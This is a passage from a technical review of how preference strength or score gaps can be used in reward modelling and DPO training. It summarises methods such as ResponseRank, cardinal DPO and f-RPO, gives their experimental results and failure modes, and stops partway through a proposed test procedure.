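Here $r$ is the true reward, $r_\theta$ is the learned one, and $y$ and $y'$ are responses drawn at random. A value of 0 means the model has learned nothing about the sizes of the gaps, and 1 means the learned gaps are proportional to the true ones. The measure doesn't depend on the units of the reward. It also doesn't depend on which response the model ranks higher, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. Computing it requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations.

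In a simulation where the judge always picked the better item, a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.53. Repeating these comparisons would have added no information about the gaps, because the judge would have picked the same item every time. The model also scored 0.53 when the judge made random errors, so most of its information about the gaps seems to have come from consistency across items rather than from choice frequencies. If so, measured gaps can add less information than the bit counts suggest.

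### How ResponseRank works

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a reward model on the order of the gaps. It works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups within which the strength signal means the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. For each comparison, compute the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. Call this difference $d$. It should be positive.
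3. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
4. Add an anchor at the bottom of the ranking, with a value fixed at 0.
5. Apply the Plackett-Luce loss to the differences and the anchor.

With $d_{(k)}$ for the difference in place $k$ of a group of $n$ comparisons, the loss is

$$-\log\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{d_{(k)}}}{1+\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{d_{(j)}}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the anchor, since $e^0=1$. The anchor trains the model on the direction of each preference, because a comparison can rank above 0 only if the preferred response has the higher reward. A group with one comparison gives $e^d/(1+e^d)$, the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix in comparisons that have no strength signal by putting each in its own group.

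Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model ranks both correctly but gives the weaker preference the larger reward difference. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two differences up or down.

| Comparison | Current difference | Push, Bradley-Terry | Push, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.77 |
| Weak preference | 1.5 | +0.18 | -0.45 |

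The Bradley-Terry loss widens both differences, while ResponseRank widens the first and narrows the second. Ordinal regression would do the same as ResponseRank if 1.5 were too large for the label.

Each ranking has to fit into a single training batch and can't contain ties, so the software splits large groups into shorter rankings. Longer rankings carry more information about the gaps but are more sensitive to noise. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the strength values in one experiment, rankings of four or five comparisons did worse than the Bradley-Terry loss, while rankings of two were much more robust.

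### Simulated choices and response times

The first tests used artificial items with known rewards. The researchers trained each reward model on 50 comparisons and repeated every test 100 times. Shorter simulated response times indicated stronger preferences. To imitate fast and slow annotators, the researchers split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a random factor. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons, with the Pearson distance correlation in parentheses.

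| Simulated judge | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better item | 77.7 (0.53) | 82.1 (0.67) | 69.0 (0.27) |
| Makes Bradley-Terry errors | 76.9 (0.53) | 80.8 (0.68) | 67.3 (0.26) |
| Follows the drift-diffusion model | 76.3 (0.50) | 77.7 (0.56) | 67.2 (0.23) |

ResponseRank matched the baseline with 61 to 83 percent of the data, or roughly 10 to 20 fewer comparisons out of 50. The reduction was smallest with the drift-diffusion judge, whose response times were the noisiest indicator of the gaps.

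Shuffled times lowered accuracy by about 9 points compared with the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas informative times raised it by 1 to 4 points. With the error-free judge, ranking all the comparisons in one group despite the differences in speed also put accuracy below the baseline, at 73.3 percent.

### Human preferences in MultiPref

The test on real preferences used MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs of responses and four annotations for each. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. For every pair, they took the direction of the preference from one annotation chosen at random, as if only one person had judged it. They compared several sources for the strength of that preference: the agreement among all four annotators, the annotator's label of "slight" or "clear", the response time, and random numbers.

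On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with prompts from outside the training data, the Bradley-Terry loss scored 52.6. ResponseRank scored 55.6 with agreement and 53.2 with the stated strength. The 3-point gain from agreement is well outside the margin of error, but the 0.6-point gain from stated strength is not statistically significant. With response times, ResponseRank scored 47.2, no better than the 47.7 it scored with random strengths.

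In the random control, where the strengths mean nothing, the ranking loss itself lowered the RewardBench 2 score by about 5 points. Using the stated strengths beat this control by 5.5 points, so they did carry useful information, but the gain only just made up for the drop caused by the ranking loss. About a third of the comparisons had no partner that the same annotator had given a different label, so their stated strength went unused.

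The next table shows the RewardBench 2 score for different shares of the training data.

| Share of training data | Bradley-Terry | Stated strength | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

When it used agreement to estimate gaps, ResponseRank needed about 70 percent of the pairs to match the Bradley-Terry loss trained on all of them. But it was 3 points behind Bradley-Terry when both used 10 percent of the data, and the two were level at 20 percent. ResponseRank reduced the data needed only once there were a few thousand pairs, which is discouraging for a developer who wants to use gaps because data is scarce.

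With half of the data, most of the 4.2-point lead on held-out MultiPref pairs disappears if the baseline trains for two passes instead of three. The Bradley-Terry loss scored 71.2 percent after three passes and 74.2 percent after two, compared with 75.4 percent for agreement. Even random strengths beat the three-pass baseline on these pairs, presumably because the ranking loss limits overfitting. Stopping earlier doesn't explain the RewardBench 2 result, because the baseline did better there with three passes.

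The information helps little if the loss can't use it well. Kaufmann and colleagues also turned the agreement into soft labels for the Bradley-Terry loss, but this raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. ResponseRank gained 3 points from the same information.

The ResponseRank paper also tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour, using four simulated control tasks such as walking and merging onto a highway, but the results are inconclusive. The difference in true reward served as the preference strength. ResponseRank's reward models were slightly more accurate than Bradley-Terry's in most settings, but the difference was nearly always within the margin of error. The policies trained on them usually earned more, though results varied widely across the five runs per setting. On the swimming task, for example, the average final reward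 was 168 with ResponseRank, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 202, and 21 with Bradley-Terry. On one of the walking tasks, ResponseRank earned less at three of the four noise levels.

### Fewer pairs can mean more judgements

The 30 percent saving on MultiPref is in pairs, but developers pay for judgements. After filtering, about 7,850 pairs were available for training, and the Bradley-Terry loss used one judgement for each. Training with agreement on 70 percent of these pairs takes four judgements for each of about 5,500 pairs, or about 22,000 in total, which is 2.8 times as many as the Bradley-Terry loss used.

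A gap signal saves money if the share of pairs still needed, multiplied by the relative cost of each pair, is below 1. The table applies this rule to the main signals, counting only annotation costs.

| Strength signal | Relative cost per pair | Saving in pairs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 4 | 75% |
| Graded judgement | 1.06 to 1.10 | 6 to 9% |
| Response time | about 1 | almost none |

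The estimated cost of graded judgements is based on the extra time that Whitfill and Slocum's annotators needed. Even a small saving in data would justify asking for grades, but annotators' stated preference strength produced no clear saving on MultiPref. Agreement between annotators had the largest benefit and by far the highest cost.

Using agreement can still be worthwhile if the extra annotations already exist, or if new pairs are harder to get than new judgements. Otherwise, the obvious alternative is to spend the same money on four times as many pairs with one judgement each. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test this, and the result is hard to predict from their learning curve because the Bradley-Terry score rose by 5.4 points between 50 and 80 percent of the data but by only 1 point between 80 and 100 percent.

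A trained scorer can supply gaps with no further human work, but if it learned from binary choices, its gaps add no new human judgements. Weighting pairs unequally can also offset part of any reduction in the data needed, because a few heavily weighted pairs then account for most of the total weight.

### What theory and earlier experiments predict

In theory, graded labels should help if they are right on average. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. They assume that this estimate is unbiased, so "slightly better" could count as 0.75 only if that were accurate on average. Under this assumption, they prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. When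 it is lower, performance on the training data is a better guide to performance on new data.

The benefit comes from removing random variation in the labels. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first response. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. Now suppose annotators can also declare a tie, which is labeled 0.5. If the label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The theorem doesn't quantify how many fewer comparisons are needed as a result.

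In an experiment to test the theory, a reward model with 27 billion parameters labeled a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Smaller reward models were trained on these labels, and their accuracy on RewardBench was averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

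Adding a tie option gained 3.4 to 3.5 points, and finer grades gained at most another 1.7. The simulated labels satisfied the unbiasedness assumption by construction, but human labels may not. The binary labels were random draws from the larger model's probabilities, so they sometimes favored the response that model scored lower. Part of the gain therefore comes from removing errors introduced by this sampling. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the label types scored within 0.9 points of each other.

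In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.6 percent with no ties and 77.5 percent when three quarters of the pairs were ties. Gemma's was 83.2 percent and 82.4 percent, respectively. Ties may be almost as useful as clear preferences, or the 8,192 clear preferences that remained may already have been enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would have distinguished the two explanations.

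Research on crowdsourcing gives reasons to doubt that people can score items as reliably as they can compare them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. Some people compared items in pairs, and others gave each item a number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and measured how often they were wrong or, for tasks with no right answer, how often people disagreed.

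| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, from numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

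Comparisons also worked better than numbers on the other two tasks, counting spelling mistakes and identifying musical pitches. People don't compare two things by first giving each a number, so asking for numbers can produce a worse order, even though sorting them should in principle give the same information as comparisons. The difference was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's answers.

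These findings are stronger evidence against rating each response separately than against strength labels, because an annotator who grades a preference sees both responses at once. Ratings did better in machine translation, where *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found five-point ratings about as reliable as pairwise preferences and easier for a model to learn from.

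Shah and colleagues also compared the smallest errors that any estimation method could guarantee from ratings and from comparisons. With $d$ items and $n$ ratings, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$. For comparisons, the error depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, but with a different noise variance and a factor that depends on how widely the items' quality varies. If quality varies widely, many comparisons have predictable outcomes and the guarantee becomes weaker. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that whether ratings or comparisons work better depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the size of the dataset.

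In this setting, measuring quality directly can reduce the number of judgements needed by a constant factor, which doesn't grow with more data. The theorem doesn't determine how large the factor is, because the upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

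If the aim is only to rank responses correctly, pairs with wider gaps need less precise reward estimates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an error in the learned reward reverses a pair only if it exceeds the gap between the two responses. The amount of data needed then depends on the size of the gaps and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to each other. Ranking does not require thousands of repeated comparisons to learn whether a gap is 4 or 5. The exact size matters more when a policy must trade quality on one prompt for quality on another.

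### When more comparisons don't help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best policy, however many there are. The claim that gaps reduce the amount of data needed is different, because it assumes that enough comparisons would eventually lead to the same result as data on gaps.

Their proof needs only two prompts and two policies. Suppose policy 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and policy 2 gives the better answer to a question about history. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about how much the improvements are worth:

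| | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better history answer | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 100 | 1 | Policy 1 |
| Developer 2 | 1 | 100 | Policy 2 |

Both developers would give the same answer to every comparison. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons must therefore return the same policy to both, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

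The proof works only if no policy gives the better answer to both prompts. If one did, both developers would choose it, and knowing the order of the answers would be enough. Some conflict between prompts seems to occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

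Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a stronger version in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as a set of $m$ strategies learned in pretraining and assume that later training only changes which strategy handles which prompt. For any algorithm that learns from order alone, some set of values makes the best available policy better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They also show that the problem remains when choices are noisy and follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model.

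One example has three prompts and three strategies, and the model has to use the same strategy for every prompt. The values below are illustrative. The last column shows each strategy's Borda count, which gives 2 points for being the best on a prompt and 1 point for being second. Earlier work showed that this voting rule is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback in this setting.

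| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, but A wins on points because C is never the best on any prompt. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest that careful reasoning is often like strategy C. Checking and revising an answer makes it a little less tidy when the first attempt was right, but fixes it when the first attempt was wrong. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, this is a worst-case result.

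### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured these values by collecting over 25,000 judgements of willingness to pay. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt from Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's HH dataset, chose the better one, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though no money changed hands. The five annotators labelled separate parts of the training data, and on a small shared set they agreed about 67 percent of the time.

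Whitfill and Slocum trained policies on these values with a squared-error loss called cardinal DPO, or CDPO:

$$\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-g\big)^2.$$

Here $g$ is the stated payment after rescaling. It is the exact target for the difference in implicit reward, so the target is five times as large for an improvement worth 5 units as for one worth 1.

Their first experiment measured how often order alone leads to the wrong choice. Each case compared two policies that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge both the individual responses and the policies as a whole. DPO, which uses only order, favored a policy that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 83.3 percent of 401 cases. CDPO, which also uses the payments, did so in 90.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO did so in 92 percent and DPO in 33 percent.

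In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B with each loss on a large dataset, using exact gaps from a reward model. CDPO had a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than DPO had after 14,000. They conclude that CDPO would still be better with a tenth of the data, but these results support at most a sevenfold reduction. The figures also come from different points in two long runs, and a separate run on a smaller dataset could turn out differently.

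In NVIDIA's experiments, by contrast, a squared-error loss on exact scores did worse than DPO. The results may differ because NVIDIA counted wins, which treats slight and large improvements equally, whereas Whitfill and Slocum averaged the reward, which gives large improvements more weight. CDPO's advantage in their experiment was greatest on pairs with wide gaps, and the two losses performed about equally on close pairs. Whether gaps reduce the data needed can therefore depend on whether the developer wants more wins or larger improvements.

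The last experiment, which used the real payments, had weaker results. On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response 51.6 percent of the time and DPO's 51.1 percent, both close to chance. Weighting each pair by the stated payment raised the figures to 56.7 and 52.8 percent. CDPO did better on differences in substance and DPO on differences in style. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9 percent of comparisons and DPO 3.8 percent.

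These results also depended heavily on $\beta$. When Whitfill and Slocum lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy rose to 65 percent and DPO's fell to 50 percent. When they raised it to 0.25, both fell to 34 percent, well below chance. CDPO still scored higher than DPO on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, but the results varied so much that the size of the benefit from real payments is very uncertain.

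## Ways gap weighting goes wrong and how to test for them

Gap-aware losses can do worse than rank-only losses even when the scores contain real information about the gaps. Several faults can cause this. A final win rate doesn't show which one is responsible, but most of them leave signs during training.

### Noisy scores

A score is an estimate, so an observed gap is the true gap plus an error. The widest observed gaps tend to be those where the error happened to point the same way as the true gap. If true gaps and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\epsilon$, the expected true gap is

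$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{true}}\mid g_{\text{obs}}]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\epsilon^2}\,g_{\text{obs}}.$$

When the two spreads are equal, the expected true gap is half the observed one. The table assumes that both are 1.

| Observed gap | Expected true gap | Overstatement | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |

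The last column supports weighting by gap, since the order is most reliable where the gap is wide. But the overstatement also grows with the gap, so the largest weights fall on the most overstated gaps. A multiplier proportional to the gap still works, because halving every gap to correct it would leave the ratios between the weights unchanged. But a margin or target set from the gap would make the separation twice as wide as the true one.

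The ratios also go wrong if the scorer is less reliable on some prompts. Suppose true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 on all prompts, while the errors in the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. About 96 percent of the observed gaps above 3 then come from the prompts with large errors. An observed gap of 3 has an expected true value of 0.6 on those prompts and 2.4 on the others, but it gets the same weight on both if the weight is based on the observed gap.

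*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public training set. A reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the right one. Multiplying the loss by the gap would push the policy toward the wrong answer with a weight of about 6.2, or about 12 times the weight on a pair with a gap of 1 and equal implicit rewards.

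A typical sign that gap weighting is amplifying the scoring model's errors is a win rate that keeps rising when the scoring model is the judge but stays flat with an independent judge. A quicker check is to have a second model judge the 10% of pairs with the largest weights. If it often prefers the response that the scoring model ranked lower, the weights are amplifying errors.

Averaging scores from several models is the most direct remedy. If true gaps and scoring errors have equal spread, adding a second scorer with independent errors raises the expected true gap from half the observed gap to two thirds. The correlation between the two scorers' gaps also estimates the shrinkage factor in the formula, so a developer can correct margins before training. Biases that both scorers share, such as a bias toward long answers, inflate this correlation. *Less is More* (2025) takes a stricter approach,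 giving a pair low priority if any one source assigns it a small gap.

Weights can't correct wrong preference labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that ordinary DPO settles at an implicit reward difference of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the label favors the first response. If 99 percent of people prefer that response, the difference is 4.6. If random errors then reverse 20 percent of the labels, $q$ falls to 79 percent and the difference falls to 1.35. Multiplying this comparison's loss by its gap doesn't change that optimum.

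### A few pairs with most of the weight

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. If each pair's gradient is equally noisy and independent of the others, the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

If one of ten pairs has a weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective number of pairs is $19^2/109$, or 3.3. Capping the large weight at 3 raises this to 8, and taking the square root of every weight instead raises it to 7.8.

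The shape of the weighting function matters more than whether gaps are used at all. If gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, weights proportional to gap size reduce the effective sample size to 64 percent of the number of pairs, and weights proportional to the squared gap reduce it to 33 percent. Occasional extreme scores lower both percentages.

During training, the fault appears as sudden jumps in gradient size and large differences between runs that vary only in random seed. Logging the effective number for each batch adds almost no overhead. A batch of 32 pairs with an effective number of 8 gives gradients about as noisy as an unweighted batch of 8. A developer can reduce this noise by flattening the weights or enlarging the batch. Capping the weights also limits the damage from the overstated gaps described above.

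### Close pairs with almost no weight

Gap weighting is based on the view that a rank-only loss gives too much weight to near-ties. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs. The model gives the better option a probability of 50 percent in a pair with a wide gap and 8 percent in a pair with a negligible one. The logistic loss applies a correction of 0.50 to the first pair and 0.92 to the second, so the near-tie gets almost twice the correction. Multiplying by gaps of 2 and 0.1 would change the corrections to 1.00 and 0.09.

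The opposite view is that a policy learns the finest distinctions from close pairs and learns the obvious ones anyway. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) therefore gives pairs with small gaps a coefficient above 1 and pairs with wide gaps a coefficient below 1. When the reward model scores the rejected output well above the preferred one, the method uses ordinary DPO, since the label may be wrong.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that close pairs are useful but that DPO is a poor way to learn from them. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps got smaller. Training on close pairs can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one.

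Their method trains with DPO on the wider pairs first, then applies a supervised loss to the preferred responses from the close pairs. (They call it MixDPO, but it has nothing to do with the method of Imai and colleagues.) It did better on AlpacaEval 2 than dropping the close pairs or continuing with DPO on them. The choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
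|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Supervised loss for gaps below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Supervised loss for gaps below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Supervised loss for gaps below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The last setting moves about half the dataset out of DPO and removes the whole benefit. Either DPO needs the pairs with medium gaps, or such a long supervised stage undoes what the model learned from DPO. The gain at the best threshold also depends on the benchmark, since the method scored 16.6 on Arena-Hard, below the 20.4 of ordinary DPO.

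A multiplier equal to the gap gives zero weight to every pair with tied scores. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated both responses equally in about 17 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. Its method instead handles ties according to their scores. If both responses score at least 7 out of 10, it applies only a supervised loss to one of them. If both score below 4, it only lowers the probability of the one labelled as worse.

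Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs separately for narrow, medium and wide gaps can reveal whether a gap-aware loss neglects close pairs. Overall accuracy may hide the problem if accuracy rises on the wide pairs and falls on the narrow ones. Adding a constant to every weight keeps some training on the close pairs, which is useful if their order is reliable enough to learn from.

### Extreme preferences

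In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of one preference follow from the odds of two others:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}}\cdot\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses this relation to show that predictions become fragile when preferences are close to certain. In its example, $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. In the data, $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.99, and two trained models each miss this figure by about 1 percent.

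| Probability that $i$ beats $k$ | Odds | Reward difference | Predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9801 | 49 | 3.9 | 0.50 |

The two models fit the data about equally well, but one predicts a nearly certain preference between $i$ and $j$, while the other predicts roughly even odds. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first case, but its formula gives 0.995.) This happens because, near certainty, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward, as the reward differences in the third column show. A developer who converts a judge's probabilities into gaps by taking log odds will therefore get very unreliable gaps for the clearest pairs.

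Nath and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model matches a preference of 100 percent only if the reward difference is infinite. Training stops short of that, but gap weighting makes the problem worse because it gives these pairs the largest weights, which push their reward differences higher.

One sign that target probabilities are too extreme is that implicit reward differences on the training pairs keep growing after held-out accuracy has levelled off. Another is that models trained with different seeds give similar predictions on the training pairs but different ones on new pairings of the same responses. Capping the target probabilities helps with both problems. Moving one preference probability $p$ by a point can move another prediction by up to $1/(4p(1-p))$ points, which is about 25 at 99 percent but only 5 at 95 percent, the highest soft label that Afsharrad and colleagues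 list. Training on all pairs in a list also helps, because the model then sees a direct comparison for each pair and doesn't have to infer it through a third response.

### Weighting by distance in rank

The best and worst responses in a list usually have the widest score gap. A loss can give that pair more weight without using scores, by counting how many places apart the two responses are ranked. If this works as well as weighting by scores, the score gaps are unnecessary.

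Ranked f-divergence preference optimization (f-RPO), which Haldar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has weights of this kind. It trains the policy to separate the distribution of responses in the preferred role from the distribution of responses in the rejected role. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss.

In a list of $k$ responses, the one in place $i$ serves as the preferred response with a weight proportional to $k-i$. Its rejected counterpart in place $j$ has a weight proportional to $j-i$. For five responses, the weights add up as follows:

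| Place | As preferred | As rejected | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | +0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | -0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | -0.54 |

With the divergence known as total variation, the loss is simply

$$-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,\sigma(\hat r_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the net weight. The push fades as an implicit reward moves far from zero in either direction, which discourages the extreme differences described above.

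The experiments covered Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines were the Plackett-Luce version of DPO and Mallows-RCPO, whose statistical model makes a ranking less likely the further it is from a central one. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
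|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

Both versions of f-RPO beat both baselines on every model, though only narrowly on the largest. The rank weights probably aren't the main reason. Haldar and colleagues tried six divergences with the same weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reverse KL reached a rank correlation of 0.165 with the target rankings, and total variation reached 0.149. The other four scored from 0.093 to 0.105, below the 0.113 of Plackett-Luce DPO, which has no rank-distance weights. Every method also used the same learning rate, which may suit some losses better than others.

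f-RPO ignores score gaps in its loss but uses them to filter the data. A reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept only lists in which the scores of neighbouring responses differed by at least 0.5. This removed all lists with near-ties and left 2,279 of 3,854.

The remaining lists would have made a good test of gap weighting, but Haldar and colleagues didn't include a gap-aware loss. Before filtering, four of the five generators had average scores between 16.7 and 18.7, while the smallest generator averaged 4.0 and came last in 80 percent of lists. The gap above last place was therefore usually much wider than the others, a difference that ranks don't capture.

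### Selecting pairs by gap

Developers can also use the gaps only to choose the training pairs, then train with an ordinary loss. This is simpler than weighting, but published advice conflicts on which pairs to choose.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that, across 21 datasets, a wider average quality gap between preferred and rejected responses strongly predicted greater improvement in the policy, and that the best results needed a minimum gap. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the idea to individual pairs of solutions to math problems, using a language model to rate each solution on five aspects of its reasoning. On hard problems, DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps came within 0.65 points of the 60 percent accuracy reached with all 16,500 pairs. The comparison was with the full set, not with 5,000 random pairs, so the full set may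 simply have contained more pairs than the model needed.

By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the pairs with the smallest gaps and gets its best results with 10 to 15 percent of the data. Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "gap", since this method measures the gap in implicit reward rather than in score. A pair can satisfy both rules if it has a wide score gap and a small implicit reward gap.

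Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit gap from the size of the score gap. The wrong answer with a 6.2-point lead gets only 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3, because the policy's implicit gap was large and in the opposite direction. Selecting pairs this way also skips those that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Training on the top 40 percent of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40 percent by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested. On newly generated data, selecting by this measure beat selecting by score gap alone by 2.6 to 2.9 points with Llama-3-8B but by less than 0.6 with Gemma-2-9B.

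The term "difficult" is similarly ambiguous. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) finds that overly difficult pairs harm training and that larger models can handle more of them. It identifies difficult pairs by their high validation loss, but a pair with a wide score gap can also have high validation loss.

The size of the gap is an incomplete guide because it leaves out how good the responses are. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) map each prompt by the average and variance of its responses' scores. The third of prompts with the highest variance forms one region, and the rest are split evenly into a region with high averages and a region with low ones. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback.

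| Training data | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 6.8 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| High variance | 6.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Low variance, low average | 7.2 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Low variance, high average | 6.7 | 5.8 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| All data | 6.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

With Llama-3-8B, the two low-variance regions have very different results, so quality matters a great deal. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the high-quality region came last, though all five results are close. The map doesn't divide the high-variance prompts by quality, so we can't tell whether high-quality responses with wide gaps would have done just as well. The Llama result with DPO also conflicts with that of Pang and colleagues, who found that wide gaps worked best with the same dataset, model family and loss. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings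 of two responses, while Lee, Kim and colleagues measured how closely four responses resembled a reference answer.

The most recent study, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the exact gap threshold may matter little. It tested an iterative form of DPO in which GPT-4o scored new responses from 0 to 6 and training used only pairs whose scores differed by at least a set minimum. Varying that minimum from 1 to 5 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points, while the choice between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. However, each threshold was run only once, and changing the threshold also changed the number of training pairs.

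### A test procedure

A fair test has to separate the information in the gaps from everything else that a gap-aware loss changes. It can run as follows:

1. **Use the same data.** Train the gap-aware loss and its rank-only version on the same lists, with the same labels and the same filter.
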